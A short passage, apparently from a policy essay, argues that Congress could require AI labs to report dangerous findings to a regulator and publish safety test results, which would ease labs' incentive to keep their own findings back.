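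Congress would have an easier time requiring disclosure. It could make labs report dangerous findings privately to an agency and publish the results of their safety tests. Labs might challenge some of these rules as compelled speech, but American law already requires companies to disclose many risks to regulators, investors and customers. Each lab also has reason to withhold its own safety findings while reading everyone else's. Such a law would help with this problem, because a lab that published its findings would know that its rivals had to do the same.
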